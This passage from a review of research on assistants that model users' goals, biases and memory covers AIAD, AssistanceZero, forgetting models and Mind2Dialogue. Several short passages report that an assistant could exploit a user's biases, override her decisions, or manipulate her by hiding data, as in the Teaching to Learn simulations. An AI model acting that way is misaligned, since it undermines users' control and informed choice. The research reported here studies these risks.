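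An assistant learns little about ρ by proposing very small changes, because they are so easy to evaluate that ρ hardly affects the user's response. It also learns little from proposing very large changes, because nearly everyone would reject them. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one that the user will probably reject. In their example, the user would accept it about 17% of the time.

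Simulations by Zhu and colleagues give mixed support for planning around what a user's response will reveal. In a task that made learning about the user essential, their planner succeeded in 81.5% of runs, against 55.5% for a simpler version that also looked two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn. In a longer task with proposals that were hard to evaluate, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, more than twice as often as methods that looked only one step ahead, but the simpler version succeeded in 76.5%. Zhu and colleagues explain that users' responses were already informative in this task, so there was less need to plan for them.

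### Advice as a safeguard

De Peuter and Kaski argue that advice is safer than automation because a user can reject bad suggestions. They add that the assistant must make itself understandable to convince the user. Their simulations can't test whether people would reject bad advice, because the simulated users were designed to usually do so. They also note that some biases may lead people to follow bad advice.

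Studies with people give some support. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), participants in a game did better with machine-generated tips, and combined them with their own experience instead of following them blindly. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), where some of the advice was poor, people avoided more of the bad suggestions when the system explained which intermediate goal each suggestion served. AIAD's experiments used recommendations without explanations, so people's ability to reject bad advice may be a weaker safeguard there than it could be.

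De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with a very accurate user model could exploit the user's biases to weaken her control. In the day trip example, an assistant that knows about the 500-metre rule could first recommend a café halfway to a distant museum, which would bring the museum within range. This helps her if she would love the museum, but a booking site that earns a commission on museum tickets could do the same to someone who wouldn't.

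An assistant can harm its user even without a conflict of interest, because someone has to decide what counts as a bias. A traveller who refuses to go more than 500 metres may just not want to walk. If the user model treats her refusal as a bias, an assistant that can act on its own may add the distant museum anyway. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an assistant maximises its estimate of a person's reward, it does better by overriding her whenever she is less than perfectly rational, unless its design also protects her right to decide.

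### Assistants that act for themselves

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did not limit the assistant to giving advice, and they tackled much larger problems. They study assistance games, in which a user and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the user knows at first. Earlier work had considered fewer than 20 possible goals. In their version of Minecraft, a block-building game, the assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

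Because a list of 1,024 hypothetical users can't cover so many goals, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the finished house and the user's next actions, and used its predictions in a tree search. The assistant places and removes blocks itself. When it builds a wall too high and the user breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the others.

They also compared user models with recordings of five people. Models that assumed people pursue their goals almost optimally, with some random error, predicted the people's actions poorly and built much faster than the people did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted actions nearly as well, built at about the human pace and produced the best assistants. The user model in De Peuter and Kaski's AIAD also assumes that people pursue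 their goals with some random error. It adds biases and limited planning, which may bring it closer to real behaviour, but nobody has compared it with recordings of people.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with human players, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper scored 1.7, and an expert human helper scored 4.0. Players needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than when they worked alone. These results are stronger evidence that an assistant can infer a goal while helping than simulations can provide. However, the players were copying a house the researchers had given them, so the study didn't test whether the assistant can help people who are still working out what they want.

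## Modelling what users know, remember and believe about the assistant

People who are still working out what they want learn as they go, partly from the assistant. When the assistant later asks for their opinion, they may repeat what it told them.

### Feedback that repeats the system's own data

Kaski's group met this problem in systems that question experts. In *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) found that a small effort from an expert made predictions more accurate, in tests with both simulated and real users. Experts often need to see the data or a summary of it to give useful answers, but they may then mistake a chance pattern for a real one. If the system counts an expert's answer as new evidence, it uses the same data twice and becomes too confident in the pattern.

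Daee, Kaski and others proposed a correction in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017). The correction is the level 3 user model described earlier, which infers the user's original knowledge from her answer by assuming that she learns in a simple, rational way.

Suppose a program predicts whether a product review is favourable from the words in it. From its data, it estimates an 80% probability that the word "compact" matters, which is odds of 4 to 1. It shows the user this estimate, and she answers 90%, or 9 to 1. Rational updating multiplies odds, so her own knowledge contributed only 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. The program should settle on 90%, because her answer already includes the data. If it treats her answer as independent of the data, it multiplies 4 by 9 and arrives at 97%. If she had just repeated the 80%, the same mistake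 would have produced 94%.

In a study with 48 students and researchers, the correction improved a program's predictions of text sentiment. The correction works less well for users who anchor on the number they see, because the system then misestimates how much they knew beforehand.

### Teaching the user or hiding the data

*Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2020) makes the user's learning from the system a goal, instead of removing its effect as the correction does. The assistant teaches the user, reversing the roles in the word-guessing game.

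In one example, a user builds a linear model, which might predict house prices as a weighted sum of variables. Floor area and number of rooms both rise with price, but they also rise together, so including both makes it hard to tell how much each one matters. This problem is called collinearity. The assistant suggests one variable at a time and observes whether the user accepts it. It can also explain collinearity, which takes more effort than making a suggestion.

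The user model says that she accepts a variable with probability

σ(w₁r + w₂c),

where r is the variable's correlation with price, c is its strongest correlation with any variable already in her model, and σ turns the sum into a probability. A user who doesn't know about collinearity has w₂ = 0, and one who does has a negative w₂. Say that r is 0.7, c is 0.9, w₁ is 4 and w₂ is either 0 or −5. The first user accepts with probability 0.94 and the second with probability 0.15. If the assistant started out undecided, one acceptance makes it 86% sure that she needs the explanation.

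The assistant could also lead her to a good model by never showing her the number of rooms. Çelikok and colleagues call this manipulation, and they measure it as the difference between the model the assistant leads her to and the one she would build alone from all the data. They proved that if a user starts with the wrong idea and the assistant can't change it, the assistant must either manipulate her or accept a worse model. The definition is broad enough to cover a navigation app that leads a driver along a route she couldn't have found herself.

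In simulations with 10 independent and 15 collinear variables, hiding variables was the best strategy when only the current data set counted. Explaining collinearity was better when the assistant gave equal weight to how well users would later do on their own. Without help on new data sets, simulated users who understood collinearity made an average of 2.2 wrong choices, compared with 12.3 for those who didn't. These results show how much understanding collinearity helps in the simulation, but not that an assistant can teach it, because the researchers assumed that each explanation succeeds half the time and that users never forget it.

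### Analysts whose goals change

Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023), in *Modeling needs user modeling*, apply similar ideas to data analysis in general. In this perspective piece, which has no experiments, they argue that an analysis depends on the analyst's purposes and choices. If doctors treat only the most severely ill patients, for example, an analyst who doesn't know this can learn little about the treatment from the share who recover.

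The proposed assistant recommends steps in the analysis. It observes the user's reaction immediately and finds out later whether the analysis succeeded. From this it infers what she is trying to achieve and how limited her planning is. In drug design, it might learn that a chemist considers only small changes to a familiar type of molecule, and stop distracting her with completely different ones.

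The article also explains why this is hard. The user's understanding and goals change during the work, so the assistant has to track them from only a few responses. Data from other users could help but would put their privacy at risk. Computation is another obstacle, as it was for the planning teacher model.

Çelikok and colleagues say that the result can be as objective as if the analyst had specified her goal at the start. This is plausible if her goal is fixed but she can't put it into words. But if her goal changes along the way, she had no complete goal at the start to compare the result with.

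### How forgetting leads to false beliefs

The simulated users in *Teaching to Learn* remembered everything they learned. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users who forget but act sensibly on what they still remember.

One of their illustrations is a search for a misplaced phone. Suppose a woman saw her phone on the kitchen windowsill three hours ago, but usually leaves it in the bedroom. If she remembers seeing it, she goes to the kitchen. If she has forgotten, she relies on habit and goes to the bedroom, which is a rational choice given her false belief about where the phone is. An assistant that also saw the phone in the kitchen, and assumes that she remembers it, will infer that she is behaving irrationally or doesn't want the phone.

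The model describes this in three steps. The user's memory at time t, h̃ₜ, depends on her previous memory, her last action and what she has just observed:

h̃ₜ ~ f_θ(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

The function f_θ describes how memories decay or change, and θ is the limit on her memory that the assistant wants to infer. She forms a belief about the state of the world, b̃ₜ = p(sₜ | h̃ₜ), from what remains in memory. She then chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(τQ(b̃ₜ, a; θ)), where Q is again the total reward she can expect and τ plays the same role as β did for the planning teacher.

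With perfect memory, the user could update her belief by adding each new observation to it. Here she recalculates it from her remaining memories, so losing one can change her belief even when nothing new has happened. Q also depends on θ, so she takes her own forgetfulness into account when she plans.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-shaped maze. The simulated user has to look into a room at the bottom to see an object, such as a ball, and then walk to the end of the T that holds the same object. She gets a higher reward for arriving sooner and nothing for choosing the wrong end. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ.

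With θ = 0, she looked once and went straight to the correct end. At 0.4, she observed the object more times before leaving. At 0.7, she sometimes forgot it on the way and went back to check. At θ = 1, she skipped the room and guessed, because she would have forgotten the object immediately and looking would only have delayed her.

### Inferring the limit from behaviour

To infer θ, the assistant runs the same model for many hypothetical users, covering a range of forgetting rates and several possible memories for each rate. After every action, it lets these memories decay, works out what each hypothetical user would believe, and calculates how likely she would be to take that action. It then gives more weight to the rates and memories that made the action likely. This method, nested particle filtering, estimates both how forgetful the user is and what she currently believes. An exact calculation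 would have to cover every possible sequence of memories, and their number grows too fast.

In the phone example, suppose the assistant starts by assigning equal probability to two rates of forgetting, 10% and 50% per hour. The chance that she still remembers the windowsill after three hours is 73% at the lower rate and 12.5% at the higher one. If she goes to the bedroom, the probability the assistant assigns to the higher rate rises to 76%. If the same thing happens the next day, it rises to 91%. If she walks straight to the kitchen on the third day, it falls to 64%.

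In the maze, the assistant's average estimate of θ was within 0.01 of the true value after 100 steps. Its error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps. Some rates were hard to tell apart at first. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the assistant could not initially distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because both lead to similar behaviour. Inference was slower and less accurate when the simulated users acted much more randomly.

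Zhu and colleagues then added an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of something she had seen, or, at a higher penalty, tell her where to go. It learned to leave users alone when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders and more instructions, with the reminders coming mainly just before they had to choose an end of the maze. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on instructions, since users would forget a reminder almost at once. These findings show more about how the assistant adapted its help than about how much the help improved users' results.

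All the users were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed. They always trusted reminders and followed instructions when they were uncertain. The assistant also knew the maze, the user's goal and the form of her forgetting, so it had to infer only θ and her current memory. Outside the maze, a woman who walks into the bedroom may have forgotten where her phone is or may want a nap, and her behaviour alone may not show which. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem. The researchers think their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

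### What users expect of the assistant

Users can also be wrong about the assistant. Colella and colleagues had observed users steering a program by distorting their answers to help it find the highest point of a curve, and Katt and Kaski simulated this behaviour. Simulated users who understood the program correctly led it to better solutions than truthful answers did, but those who misunderstood it made its performance worse.

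Another of their simulations involved a recommender whose users chose which suggested items to label. The system performed well when users labelled items at random. It performed poorly when they labelled only the best and worst items, although Katt and Kaski consider this a reasonable thing to do, possibly because the labels no longer represented what the user saw. If a user honestly rates only the one film she loved and the one she hated out of every ten, the recommender learns nothing directly about the other eight.

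A system can reduce mistaken steering by making itself easier to predict. That may not help with the film viewer, who may understand the recommender well but not bother to rate average films. In that case, the recommender needs a model of how she chooses what to rate. Katt and Kaski say that their user models still need to be checked for realism, and they leave open what a system should assume about what its users believe about it.

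### Tests with experts

Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022) tested a user model with a professional chemist in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*. Kaski and researchers at the drug company AstraZeneca are among the co-authors. Their system shows molecules to the chemist, learns a scoring function from her feedback, and passes that function to a program that generates new molecules.

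Most of the tests used simulated chemists. In one, the system had to learn which molecules are active at DRD2, a dopamine receptor. It chose which molecules to ask about by balancing promising ones against uncertain ones. With noise-free answers, the average score of the generated molecules reached 0.6 out of 1 after fewer than 70 questions and nearly 0.8 after fewer than 170.

The researchers then repeated the DRD2 test with a medicinal chemist, who was one of the paper's authors. Over three runs of 100 questions, the average score rose from 0.18 to 0.52. The best run went from 0.33 to 0.85, while another did not improve because it started from poor data. These results are encouraging, but they come from one person who knew the project, and the molecules were scored by a computer model instead of a laboratory test. The user model was also simpler than the others in this section, as it represented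 the chemist's judgement of molecules but not how her knowledge might change as she saw more of them.

*Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024), which Kaski also co-authored, does model changing knowledge, but only with simulated users. An assistant and a user search for the highest point of a landscape neither fully knows. The assistant picks the horizontal coordinate, then the user picks the vertical one, and both see the height there. The assistant therefore has to pick a horizontal coordinate for which the user is likely to pick a good vertical one.

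It infers how eager she is to explore and how slowly she changes her mind. After each result, the model mixes her old belief with the belief that a perfect reasoner would reach:

new belief = α · old belief + (1 − α) · rational update.

At α = 1, she ignores new evidence completely. The assistant initially assumes that she knows nothing about the landscape, even when she does, and updates its estimate of her knowledge during the search.

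After 20 rounds, teams with this assistant scored 6 to 10 points higher, out of 100, than teams whose assistant ignored the user and chose what it rated best. The exception was when neither side had any prior knowledge. A version given the user's actual knowledge and traits from the start had no clear advantage over the one that inferred them. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues take this as a sign that the inference works. It could also mean that much of the gain comes from planning ahead, and that the details of the user model matter less.

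A better score didn't always mean the user learned more. Simulated users were most certain about the height of the maximum when the assistant chose positions at random, because they had seen more of the landscape. The planning assistant also needed about a minute per move, too long for real-time use with people.

### Explicit models and trained language models

Researchers can also train a language model to respond to people's beliefs and goals without a formula for how people think. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose moods, goals and beliefs changed. A teacher model was given these mental states and wrote replies, which a smaller model then learned to imitate from the conversation alone.

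The two approaches need different data. Zhu and colleagues' assistant estimated a user's memory limit from fewer than 100 actions, but only after the researchers had given it a complete model of the maze and computed how users with 11 different forgetting rates would behave. Wang and colleagues used 8,244 training examples, on top of the text their language models had already learned from. They needed no formal model of each task, and the trained assistant can draw on whatever a new user tells it.

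The explicit model is easier to inspect. A developer can see that the assistant estimates θ at 0.7, compare this estimate with the user's behaviour and correct it. Mind2Dialogue trains a model to give suitable replies without requiring it to represent the user's state in any particular form. If the model gives bad advice, the developer can't easily tell whether it misjudged the user's beliefs or inferred them correctly and still chose a bad reply.

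Language models cover far more tasks than the memory model, which has been tested in only one small maze. The simulated conversations range from everyday errands to grief. Training raised the share of replies that followed a user's stated or implied preferences by 27 to 41 percentage points in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, GPT-5-mini, a commercial model without this training, beat the trained version of one of them, Qwen, on all four personalisation measures.

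Better personalisation didn't always come with better reasoning about beliefs. On a test of inferring what a story character believes from what she has seen, Qwen gained 13 points and Llama gained 25, but OLMo lost 8. OLMo also became worse at predicting what the character would do, although it had improved at following users' preferences.

Both approaches depend on simulated mental states. Wang and colleagues say that the mental states in their simulator are not measurements of real users. Human reviewers approved 98% of a sample of 1,240 conversations for coherence and consistency with the simulated user, but this doesn't show that real people think like the simulated user.
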